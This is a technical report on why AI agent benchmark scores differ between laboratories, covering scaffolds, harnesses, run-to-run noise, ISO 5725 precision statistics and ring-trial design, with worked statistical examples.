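# Comparing AI agent capability scores between laboratories: how far they differ and how to run a ring trial

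## What goes into an agent score, and what it means for laboratories to agree

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a command line or a file editor, and reacting to their results until it finishes or reaches a limit. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what agents can do. A benchmark is a set of tasks, each with a check for success at the end, and the usual score is the percentage of tasks the agent passes. Model developers, government institutes, companies and university groups all run benchmarks. In this report, a laboratory is any team that runs a benchmark and reports a score. Two laboratories that test the same model on the same benchmark often report different scores.

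Part of the reason is that a model cannot act alone. It becomes an agent when combined with a scaffold, the software that prompts it, gives it tools, manages its context and determines when it stops. A model and a particular scaffold together make up a system. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment with its own files, software and network rules. A separate program, the harness, runs the evaluation by starting the sandboxes, assigning tasks, enforcing limits and collecting scores. Laboratories choose or build many of these parts themselves, and their choices can change scores considerably. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) compares results for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. The model scored 45.9% with a standardized scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's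 own coding product.

Gaps of that size matter to people who never run an evaluation. Readers of a leaderboard assume that it ranks the models. Readers of a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests, compare its scores with those on a rival's card. Regulators have more at stake if they attach duties to a score. A rule for models that score at least 50% would cover Claude Opus 4.5 if it were tested with Claude Code, but not if it were tested with SEAL. This is one reason it matters that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for reproducible evaluations. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* adds that readers do not agree on what the score describes. They treat it as a property of the model when they compare papers, of the benchmark when they track the field's progress, and of the agent when they decide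 what to deploy.

### One coding task, from start to score

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes an example task in which the agent must fix a login system that lets intruders in when the password field is empty. Suppose two laboratories give this task to the same model and both report running "the same benchmark".

The harness first starts a sandbox containing the faulty code and passes on the task text. The text is probably identical between laboratories because it comes with the benchmark, but the sandbox may differ. One laboratory may have a newer version of some library, less memory, or an internet connection that the other lacks. If a task draws on the live web, the date of the test also matters. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult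 web searches. When another team took a snapshot of the web content behind it, a substantial portion of the original answers had changed or become inaccessible.

Next the scaffold adds its own instructions and a description of each tool. Zhu and colleagues compare a prompt of about 200 words, which only fixes an output format, with one of about 2,000 words that also contains worked examples and a procedure for planning and replanning. A published "tool-use score" could come from either prompt. Tool descriptions also vary, partly because OpenAI's and Google's interfaces accept different formats. A laboratory that tests models from both companies must either cut each tool down to what both accept or maintain two versions of it.

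The provider that returns the model's reply can change it. Some providers filter content more strictly than others, and a request about getting past a login might trigger a filter. A reader of the score can't tell such a refusal from a lack of ability. Where the model's weights are public, laboratories may also run them on different inference engines (the programs that compute the model's output), whose implementations differ slightly.

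If the reply contains a tool call, the scaffold parses it. Some models write their calls as plain text. If such a call contains a stray comma, a strict parser records a failed call, while a lenient one repairs the comma and continues. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark that ran 14 models under one scaffold, the tool schema rejected 3.3% of all calls as malformed. After a valid call, the scaffold executes the command in the sandbox and appends the result to the history. When the history outgrows the model's context window, one scaffold drops the oldest messages and another summarizes them. In the login task, those messages may well include the model's first reading of the authentication code.

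The loop runs until the model signals that it is finished or reaches a limit. These limits are hard to equalize across scaffolds. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared three open-source scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, using the same instructions, tests, sandbox service and model gateway, and a limit of 900 seconds per attempt. Goose and OpenHands-SDK also stopped after 40 turns, but OpenCode exposed no turn limit through the harness, so only the time limit applied to it. A time limit also allows fewer turns when the provider is slow.

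The next component is the grader. Anthropic attaches five kinds of check to the login task. Tests confirm that the repaired system rejects empty and null passwords. A language model marks the quality of the code against a rubric, standard analysis programs scan it for faults, and a fourth check looks for a blocked login in the security log. The fifth requires that the agent used particular tools to read files, edit them and run the tests. Anthropic includes all five to show the range and notes that coding evaluations typically rely on tests and a rubric. The tool check shows how a grader can conflict with a scaffold. An agent whose only tool is a command line would fail this check even with a perfect repair, because its scaffold has no tool called "edit_file".

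Graders can also contain requirements that the task text omits. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found a task that asks for a script without saying where to put it, although the tests look for it in one particular place. A good agent that puts the script elsewhere fails, and its choice of folder may depend on where its scaffold starts.

Last, the harness turns attempts into a percentage. If an agent succeeds in 75% of its attempts at each task, counting single attempts gives a score of 75%. With three attempts per task, a laboratory that requires at least one success (pass@3) will report about 98%, and a laboratory that requires all three to succeed (pass^3) will report about 42%.

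### Scaffold and harness in the sources

Authors often use the two words interchangeably. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces how the meaning of "harness" changed. In software testing, it means the scripts that run code under controlled conditions. In machine learning, it came to mean the software that runs a benchmark, and later the layer that turns a model into an agent. *Harness Engineering* (2026) notes that the same word is now used for software that wraps an agent (an evaluation harness) and software that wraps a model (an agent harness).

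Other sources use these terms differently. Anthropic treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms. Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), uses "scaffolding" for the prompt, the tool descriptions and the handling of context, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model, but notes that products such as Claude Code use "harness" for everything except the model. In *SpatialBench* (2025), a biology benchmark, "harness" also includes the runtime environment. So if two laboratories are said to have "used the same harness", they may have run different agents with the same sandboxes and grader, or the same agent in different sandboxes, and it is worth checking which. Using "scaffold" only for what wraps the model and "harness" only for what runs the evaluation avoids the ambiguity.

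### The MMLU case of 2023, and what agents add

This kind of disagreement predates agents. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with four options per question. In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that LLaMA, then its top model, had an MMLU score well below the one in the paper that introduced LLaMA. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face ran the same questions through three implementations of the test: the original code from a team at UC Berkeley, Stanford's HELM, and the evaluation harness that the leaderboard used, from the non-profit EleutherAI.

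| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

The prompts differed only in small details, such as a line naming the subject or the word "Choices" before the options. The scoring rules differed more. The original code compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D and chose the highest. HELM required the model to produce the letter, so a model whose most likely next word was something else scored zero on that question. EleutherAI's code compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including both letter and text. Hugging Face did not measure the effects of prompt and scoring separately.

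In the table, Falcon-40B ranks third of the four models under two implementations and first under EleutherAI's. The same EleutherAI code raised GPT-NeoX-20B's score but lowered LLaMA-65B's by 15 points, so no single correction could convert one laboratory's scores into another's. The harness's maintainers fixed the discrepancy by rewriting their MMLU code to match the original, but scores still differed between laboratories. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites a Gemini model that scored 71.8% in its developer's paper and 65.22% when others tested it. It says that many developers publish too little about their prompts for anyone else to recreate the test.

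All this happened on a test in which each question takes one reply, with no tools, sandbox or time limit. An agent may need dozens of replies for one task, each depending on the earlier ones. Zhu and colleagues argue that small divergences that hardly matter in a single reply can lead an agent to make different tool calls and take a different course. Suppose, for illustration, that a difference between inference engines changes the agent's action at one step in a hundred. About 40% of fifty-step attempts would then contain at least one changed action. Many of those changes would be harmless, because an agent can read an error message and try again. Working in steps therefore absorbs some differences as well as amplifying others, and how far the two effects cancel has to be measured.

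Agents also depend on software that can change between tests. *Claw-Eval* does not test models inside commercial coding products because nobody can reproduce a score once the product updates.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard terms for describing agreement between laboratories. In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) urged AI researchers to adopt them, arguing that a benchmark is a measuring instrument and that nobody should compare two systems without stating the benchmark's precision. The main definitions are in ISO 5725, an International Organization for Standardization standard whose first part is *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (ISO, 2023).

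Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory measures identical items with the same method, operator and equipment within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different laboratories, with different operators and equipment, measure identical items with the same method. Both are usually expressed as standard deviations. They describe only precision and not trueness, ISO's term for closeness to the true value, so laboratories that share a faulty grader can agree perfectly on a wrong score.

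ISO 5725 defines reproducibility for results obtained with "the same method", so if two laboratories use different scaffolds, it would seem to class their scores as results of two methods. The gap between the scores would then not count as a failure of reproducibility. The international vocabulary of metrology from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) does allow different measurement procedures under reproducibility conditions, and it recommends stating what changed and what stayed the same. Reports of agent scores need to include that statement, because reproducibility with a shared scaffold and reproducibility with each laboratory's own scaffold are different quantities, and the second will usually be worse.

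Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, showed that the vocabulary also applies to machine learning. Five teams had scored one text classifier eight times in total, with results from 0.680 to 0.732. One team got 0.680 on a Mac and 0.722 in a Docker container (a packaged software environment) with the same code and random seed. Belz recommends measuring repeatability first, because variation between laboratories is hard to interpret without knowing how much a single laboratory's results vary.

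The standard model makes that advice exact. In the notation of Takeshita, Morita and Suzuki (2026), in *Bootstrap-based estimation and inference for measurement precision under ISO 5725*, the score from run *j* in laboratory *i* is

Y_ij = μ + L_i + E_ij

where a run is one attempt at every task in the benchmark, μ is the general mean, L_i is the amount by which laboratory *i* tends to sit above or below that mean, and E_ij is the variation from run to run. The model treats L_i and E_ij as independent and assumes that run-to-run variation is equally large in every laboratory. The variances then add:

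σ_R² = σ_L² + σ_r²

Reproducibility variance equals between-laboratory variance (σ_L²) plus repeatability variance. Takeshita and colleagues warn that engineers who run "Gauge R&R" studies, a common industrial check on measuring equipment, use "reproducibility" for σ_L² alone, so their reproducibility figures leave out the variation between runs.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the standard deviation between runs, σ_r, is 2 percentage points and the standard deviation between laboratories, σ_L, is 3. Then σ_R is the square root of 13, or about 3.6 points. If the variation is roughly normal, two runs in one laboratory will differ by less than 5.5 points 95% of the time, and two runs in different laboratories by less than 10. If each laboratory averages ten runs, σ_r² is divided by ten but σ_L² is unchanged, so the 10 points shrink only to 8.5. More runs cannot remove disagreement that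 comes from the laboratories' choices of prompt, parser, provider and grader, all of which are included in L_i.

### Ring trials and proficiency tests

Estimating these variances requires several laboratories to test the same things. In its glossary, the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) calls such an exercise an *interlaboratory comparison*. Usually, a coordinator plans it, obtains the items and sends them out with instructions. The participants then measure the items and report back, and the coordinator evaluates the results. The coordinator also has to specify the purpose of the comparison, which can vary.

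A ring trial estimates how precise a test method is. The second part of ISO 5725, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), prescribes the basic design, in which each laboratory measures the same sample several times under repeatability conditions. For agents, each laboratory would run the same model on the same tasks several times, and the results would be used to estimate σ_r and σ_L. A wide spread between laboratories is evidence of a problem with the method or its instructions.

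IUPAC's *proficiency testing* entry defines a proficiency test as an evaluation of each participating laboratory's performance against criteria set in advance, with the laboratories working unsupervised. The coordinator compares each result with an assigned value, and the laboratory is responsible for explaining a result far from that value.

The names for these exercises overlap more than their purposes do. IUPAC's entry for *ring test* describes a single exercise that both assesses the method and compares the laboratories, though IUPAC elsewhere advises against using "ring test" and "round robin" in formal documents. ISO separates the two purposes and gives proficiency testing its own standard, ISO 13528. There is a practical reason to separate them for agents too, and to hold the ring trial before any proficiency test. Unless an outside requirement sets the tolerance, a coordinator who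 does not know σ_L and σ_r has little basis for deciding how far a laboratory's score may acceptably be from the assigned value.

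## Measuring how much a score moves between repeated runs

A laboratory that runs the same agent twice on the same tasks without changing anything will usually get two different scores. This variation is the σ_r of the previous section, and a laboratory can measure it on its own.

### Why identical setups give different scores

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the serving software normally picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so identical prompts should produce identical replies.

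Repeated runs at temperature zero often give different outputs because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order depends on the graphics processors and on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. If two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four open models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, one small reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 points across the combinations. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, which magnifies the effect. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the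 same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1 point.

A laboratory that reaches a model through a provider's interface controls none of this. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab as explaining that replies vary mainly because server load changes, which changes the batch size. In a small test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a fixed prompt at temperature zero produced one reply when sent alone and a different one when sent in a batch of eight copies. The two replies differed from token 58 onwards. Batches of 32 and 128 copies produced the same reply as the prompt sent alone. The test shows that batch size can change a reply, but it does not measure how often this happens.

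Tools also add variation. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that fixing the random seed cannot prevent a timeout or keep a web page unchanged. A build that finishes just inside a tool's time limit on one run may exceed it on the next, so the agent gets an error message instead of a result. Whatever its source, a difference between runs becomes part of the agent's history, which every later step depends on.

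### Ten runs of each configuration

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the combined effect on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an agent must resolve an issue reported on GitHub. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperatures (zero and the value recommended for each model), and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times, which makes 60,000 attempts. These are the mean scores in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in percentage points:

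| Model | Temperature | nano-agent scaffold | R2E-Gym scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Devstral-2 with nano-agent at temperature zero scored 60.6% on its worst run and 66.6% on its best, so a team that ran it only once could have published either figure.

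The standard deviation was no lower at temperature zero than at the recommended temperature in any of the six configurations, and it exceeded 1.5 points in three of them. Ten runs fix a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value, so the apparent increases may be due to chance. Temperature zero also reduced what DeepSWE-preview could do, lowering its score by 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) had advised against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because it alters the model's behaviour.

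These models are modest by late-2026 standards, but newer agents' scores vary too. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark of program optimization, ran eight recent agents three times each and found standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points. The same agents came first, second and last every time, while those in between swapped adjacent ranks.

Bjarnason and colleagues compared the trajectories of repeated attempts to find where they first differed. A trajectory is the full sequence of the agent's messages and the tools' replies. The first difference typically came within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, its median position was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature zero.

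In one example from Bjarnason and colleagues, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. Two attempts at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the syntax. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and passed. The researchers expect longer tasks to amplify such differences, though they did not test this by varying task length.

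### Success on repeated attempts at the same task

A mean score hides how the successes fall across tasks. Pass@k (at least one of *k* attempts succeeds) and pass^k (all *k* succeed) bring this out. If an agent makes *m* attempts at each of *N* tasks and succeeds *c_i* times on task *i*, the estimates are:

pass@k = (1/N) Σ [1 − C(m − c_i, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) Σ [C(c_i, k) / C(m, k)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For *k* = 1, both equal the ordinary mean score.

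DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Devstral-2 with nano-agent was more consistent, at 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% respectively. The largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5 in any configuration was 24.9 points. The paper's introduction calls this the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, but the gap between pass^5 and pass@5 is larger. For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, it was 37.4 points.

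If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of solving every task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together, so its chances must differ widely from task to task. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, shows such a pattern directly. In five identical runs on 32 test items, one agent passed 15 items every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

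*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores how consistently a model passes or fails the same task across repeated runs. The researchers ran 15 models five times on each task of GAIA, a 165-task test of general assistants, and of a 26-task subset of τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Their score, outcome consistency, is the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. A task contributes 1 if the model always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the model passes half the time.

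Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than the team's overall measure of reliability, which also covers robustness and predictability. The team set the temperature to zero to exclude sampling variation, but reasoning models do not offer that setting and kept their defaults, so their results still include it. The team also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and another might have given different results.

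The same team's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (Princeton University, 2026) urged the US standards agency NIST to treat repeated runs as a required part of an evaluation protocol, because two agents with equal accuracy can fail in different ways. One may fail on the same tasks every time, while the other fails on different tasks each run.

### The noise of a run on a fixed task list

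These differences between tasks determine how much a score moves. Let *p_i* be the probability that the agent passes task *i* on one attempt. The result is 1 with probability *p_i* and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p_i(1 − p_i). That is 0.25 for a task the agent passes half the time and zero for a task it always passes or always fails. If attempts are independent, their variances add. With *K* runs of *N* tasks, the total number of passes has variance K Σ p_i(1 − p_i). The mean score is this total divided by NK, so its variance is the total's variance divided by N²K²:

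Var(mean score) = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / (N²K)

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) and *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) use the same result. For a single run, the square root of this variance is σ_r.

In an invented example, an agent attempts 100 tasks. It always passes 43, never passes 21 and passes each of the other 36 half the time. Its expected score is 61%, and the average of p_i(1 − p_i), where p_i is the probability of passing task i, is 0.09. The variance of one run's score is then 0.09/100, or 9/10,000, which gives a standard deviation of 3.0 points. The mean of five runs has a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

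Many reports instead use the binomial formula, which takes the square root of s(1 − s)/N for a score *s* on N tasks. For a score of 61% on 100 tasks, it gives 4.9 points. The formula treats the tasks as a random draw from a larger pool, so the result also includes variation from drawing easier or harder tasks. In the example, s(1 − s) is 0.238, of which 0.09 comes from variation between attempts and 0.148 from differences in difficulty between tasks. Two laboratories that use the same task list have the same mix of easy and hard tasks, so the variation from drawing tasks can't explain a difference between their scores.

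The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 3.0 × √2, or 4.2 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 8.3, so two runs must differ by about 8 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. ISO calls this threshold the repeatability limit. With the binomial figure, the threshold would be 13.5 points, and a coordinator would dismiss a real disagreement of 10 points as noise.

The larger figure is the right one for estimating how the agent would do on new tasks of the same kind. Repeated runs improve that estimate only a little. Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models five times on 99 programming problems, without tools. About 80% of the problems passed all five times or failed all five, and for the median model, unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval for new problems by only 14%. Treating each model's 495 results as independent made the interval about twice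 as wide as it should be for the same 99 problems and about half as wide as it should be for new ones.

The measurements from SWE-bench Verified are consistent with this. For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym and Devstral-2 with nano-agent, at their recommended temperatures, the binomial formula predicts standard deviations of 2.1 and 2.2 points, but the observed values were 1.5 and 1.1. The observed values imply that two runs would disagree on about 22% of tasks for DeepSWE-preview and 12% for Devstral-2. Attempts at the same task diverge within a few dozen tokens, so most of those early differences must leave the outcome unchanged.

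### Estimating the noise and checking its assumption

A laboratory can estimate the average of p_i(1 − p_i) from a few runs without knowing the true *p_i*. For each task, it computes p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) from the pass rate observed over K runs and multiplies it by K/(K − 1), because a small number of runs understates the variation. It then averages the results over the tasks. With two runs, the estimate is half the share of tasks whose result changed, so if 18 of 100 tasks changed, it is 0.09. One run gives no estimate, because every p̂_i is then 0 or 1.

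The same correction applies to published consistency scores. Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), an outcome consistency of 0.71 from five runs also corresponds to a corrected average p(1 − p) of about 0.09.

Wang recommends this method over taking the standard deviation of a few run scores. In a simulation of five runs on 100 tasks with a 50% pass rate, the estimate from run scores had about 500 times the variance of the task-level estimate. A laboratory should still compute both, because the task-level method assumes that attempts are independent. An outage or a change in the provider's software can affect the results of many tasks at once, making the run scores spread more than the formula predicts.

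*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran the same 95 tool-use tasks 23 times. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the attempts were independent, the expected standard deviation at that mean would be at most 4.7 points, and it would be that high only if every task were equally hard. The larger observed value may mean that the attempts were not independent, but it doesn't prove this, because with 23 runs the estimate of 5.4 is uncertain by about 0.8 points.

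In that benchmark, a language model judged the results and rewrote its marking points on every run. The formula still holds if this judge noise acts on each task separately, because *p_i* is then the chance that the judge passes an attempt. But judge noise can be a large part of the total variation between runs. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.2 points over three complete runs for two models. When fixed recordings of each model's attempts were judged three times, the standard deviations were 0.8 and 0.95 points.

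### Choosing the number of runs

A laboratory can begin with two or three runs, as Zhou and colleagues advise, and estimate σ_r from the task results. How many more it needs depends on the smallest gap it wants to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues give the standard calculation for comparing two means. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap Δ at the 5% significance level, each side needs

K ≥ 2 × (2.8 σ_r / Δ)²

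runs. Their median σ_r on 500 tasks was 1.5 points, and the invented list of 100 tasks has a σ_r of 3.0.

| True gap between the two scores | Runs each, σ_r = 1.5 | Runs each, σ_r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9 | 36 |
| 3 points | 4 | 16 |
| 5 points | 2 | 6 |
| 10 points | 1 | 2 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many runs. Short task lists also require more runs, because each run averages over fewer attempts. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports an extreme case in which the only task was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Six pairings of agent and model were run 52 times each. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was larger than the whole spread between the six averages. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that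 telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

Runs used to measure repeatability should also be done close together, because the provider may change the model's software between runs that are months apart. If a laboratory has to spread its runs out, it should record the date of each run.

After the first few, extra runs add little to an estimate of how far laboratories differ, because repetition does not change σ_L. If σ_L and σ_r are both 3 points, the standard deviation of the laboratories' means is 4.2 points with one run each, 3.3 with five and 3.1 with ten, so five runs give most of the reduction possible through repetition.

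## Estimating the effect of the scaffold and the prompt

Once a laboratory knows how much its own scores vary between runs, it can look for the causes of any remaining disagreement with other laboratories. The scaffold is a good place to start because it is involved in every step of an attempt. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, considers the scaffold the most influential choice in setting up an agent benchmark, but published estimates of its effect range from nothing measurable to more than 40 points.

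### How a scaffold changes an attempt

The tool set determines how much an agent can do in one step. An agent with only a command line finds a function by running search commands and reading the output, which fills its context. A scaffold can instead hand the search to a subagent, a separate model session that returns only what it found. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* collects *SWE-bench Pro* results that rose by 2.1 to 2.2 points when one such subagent, WarpGrep, was added to an otherwise unchanged setup. The figures come from Morph, the company that makes WarpGrep. By the calculation in the previous section, confirming a 2-point gain takes about nine runs of each setup, even with 500 tasks.

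Tool calls often fail, and the scaffold determines what the agent sees when they do. An exact error message makes the call easier to correct than a bare "invalid call" does. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search agents' logs for such failures. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, which test scientific programming and the reproduction of published research, almost every attempt included a failed call, even when the agent solved the task. Agents that corrected a failed call or a missed instruction were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. This is only a correlation, since recovery may be easier on easier tasks.

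Some scaffolds handle error recovery for the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines ComtradeBench, in which an agent downloads trade records page by page from an unreliable service, cleans them and submits them. The benchmark's original scaffold handles retries, paging, duplicates and submission. On the benchmark's published leaderboard, a script with no language model scored 96.8, compared with 97.5 for the best models.

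The researchers then ran seven models on one task and scored them by comparing the submitted data with the true records. With the original scaffold, all seven submitted identical files and scored a perfect 1.0. With a scaffold that made the models do the work themselves, four still scored 1.0, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B scored zero. If two laboratories each used a different one of these scaffolds, their scores would differ only for the three weaker models.

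Prompts affect scores less directly. Many scaffolds tell the agent to write a plan or keep a to-do list, which helps it stay on task but can also make it stick to a bad plan. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes an attempt in which Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at step four that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

A scaffold's prompt can also contradict the benchmark's. AssistantBench, a test of web research, tells agents to return a blank answer if they cannot find the information. One scaffold told them to return an answer anyway and set a separate field to "false". Kapoor and colleagues found that models sometimes put their explanation for abstaining in the answer field, which lowered their scores.

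Stopping rules matter because models sometimes act as if a user were present. At the end of many attempts in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, GPT-5 offered to do more work if the user wanted it, although there was no user. A scaffold that treats any message without a tool call as final ends the attempt there, but another may tell the agent to continue.

Long prompts, subagents and repeated planning use tokens, so the same token budget allows fewer steps in an elaborate scaffold than in a simple one. To check whether the budget was limiting Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, METR raised it from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the preliminary result barely changed.

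### What the agent remembers: ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent gaps come from how scaffolds handle context. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. Its score depends on which levels an agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two scaffolds for one model, which ARC Prize calls harnesses.

The Standard setup gives every provider's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

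| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, uses the best score from each column, and those scores come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap ranges from 36 percentage points at "max" to 80 at "low", so the scaffold also changed how much the effort setting mattered. A laboratory that tested effort levels only with the Provider Adapter would conclude that effort makes almost no difference.

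A model that loses its reasoning after each move has to work out the game again. Consistent with this, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens on the games that the model solved under both setups. The loss of reasoning may also explain why "none" unexpectedly beat "low" on the Standard setup. With no hidden reasoning to lose, the model may have put more into its notes, though ARC Prize did not test this.

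ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100% for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that it reached this score only with a provider adapter.

Scores for two earlier models had already prompted an argument about which setup is fair. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a record 30.2% for that model. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes a threefold increase in score to retaining the reasoning and condensing old context. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI put Sol ahead of Opus 5 on this basis. OpenAI used its own test environment, so its figures are not exactly comparable with ARC Prize's.

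ARC Prize replied that official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. This is reasonable, because each developer could otherwise tune the scaffold until its own model looked best. But an identical interface can lower one model's score more than another's if only one of them depends on what the interface discards. ARC Prize now reports results from the two setups separately, with labels. The labels also matter for tracking progress, because the rise from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 99.9% comes from changing both the model and the scaffold. On the standard setup, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

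### Large gaps on coding tasks

For software engineering, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* collects cases in which the model stayed the same and the scaffold changed:

| Benchmark | Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% (SEAL) | 55.4% (Claude Code) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | 58.6% (SWE-agent) | 72–75% (xAI's own scaffold) |
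| Terminal-Bench 2 | GPT-5.4 | 69.7% (before automated tuning) | 77.0% (after tuning) |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% (HAL generalist) | 68% (SWE-agent) |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5 | 12% (HAL generalist) | 46% (SWE-agent) |

The SWE-bench Pro gap of 9.5 points is about twice the range of the six leading models under SEAL, whose scores ran from 41.0% to 45.9%. If one of those models were tested in SEAL and another in Claude Code, the difference between their scores could reflect the scaffolds more than the models.

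These cases are not a random sample, because developers have reason to publish the scaffold that improved their model's score, and automated tuning keeps changes that raise scores. Epoch AI warns that customizing the scaffold for each model risks fitting it to the benchmark. Its figures for SWE-bench Verified are also maxima, with differences between scaffolds of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds will grow as a team compares more of them, even if some of that gap is noise.

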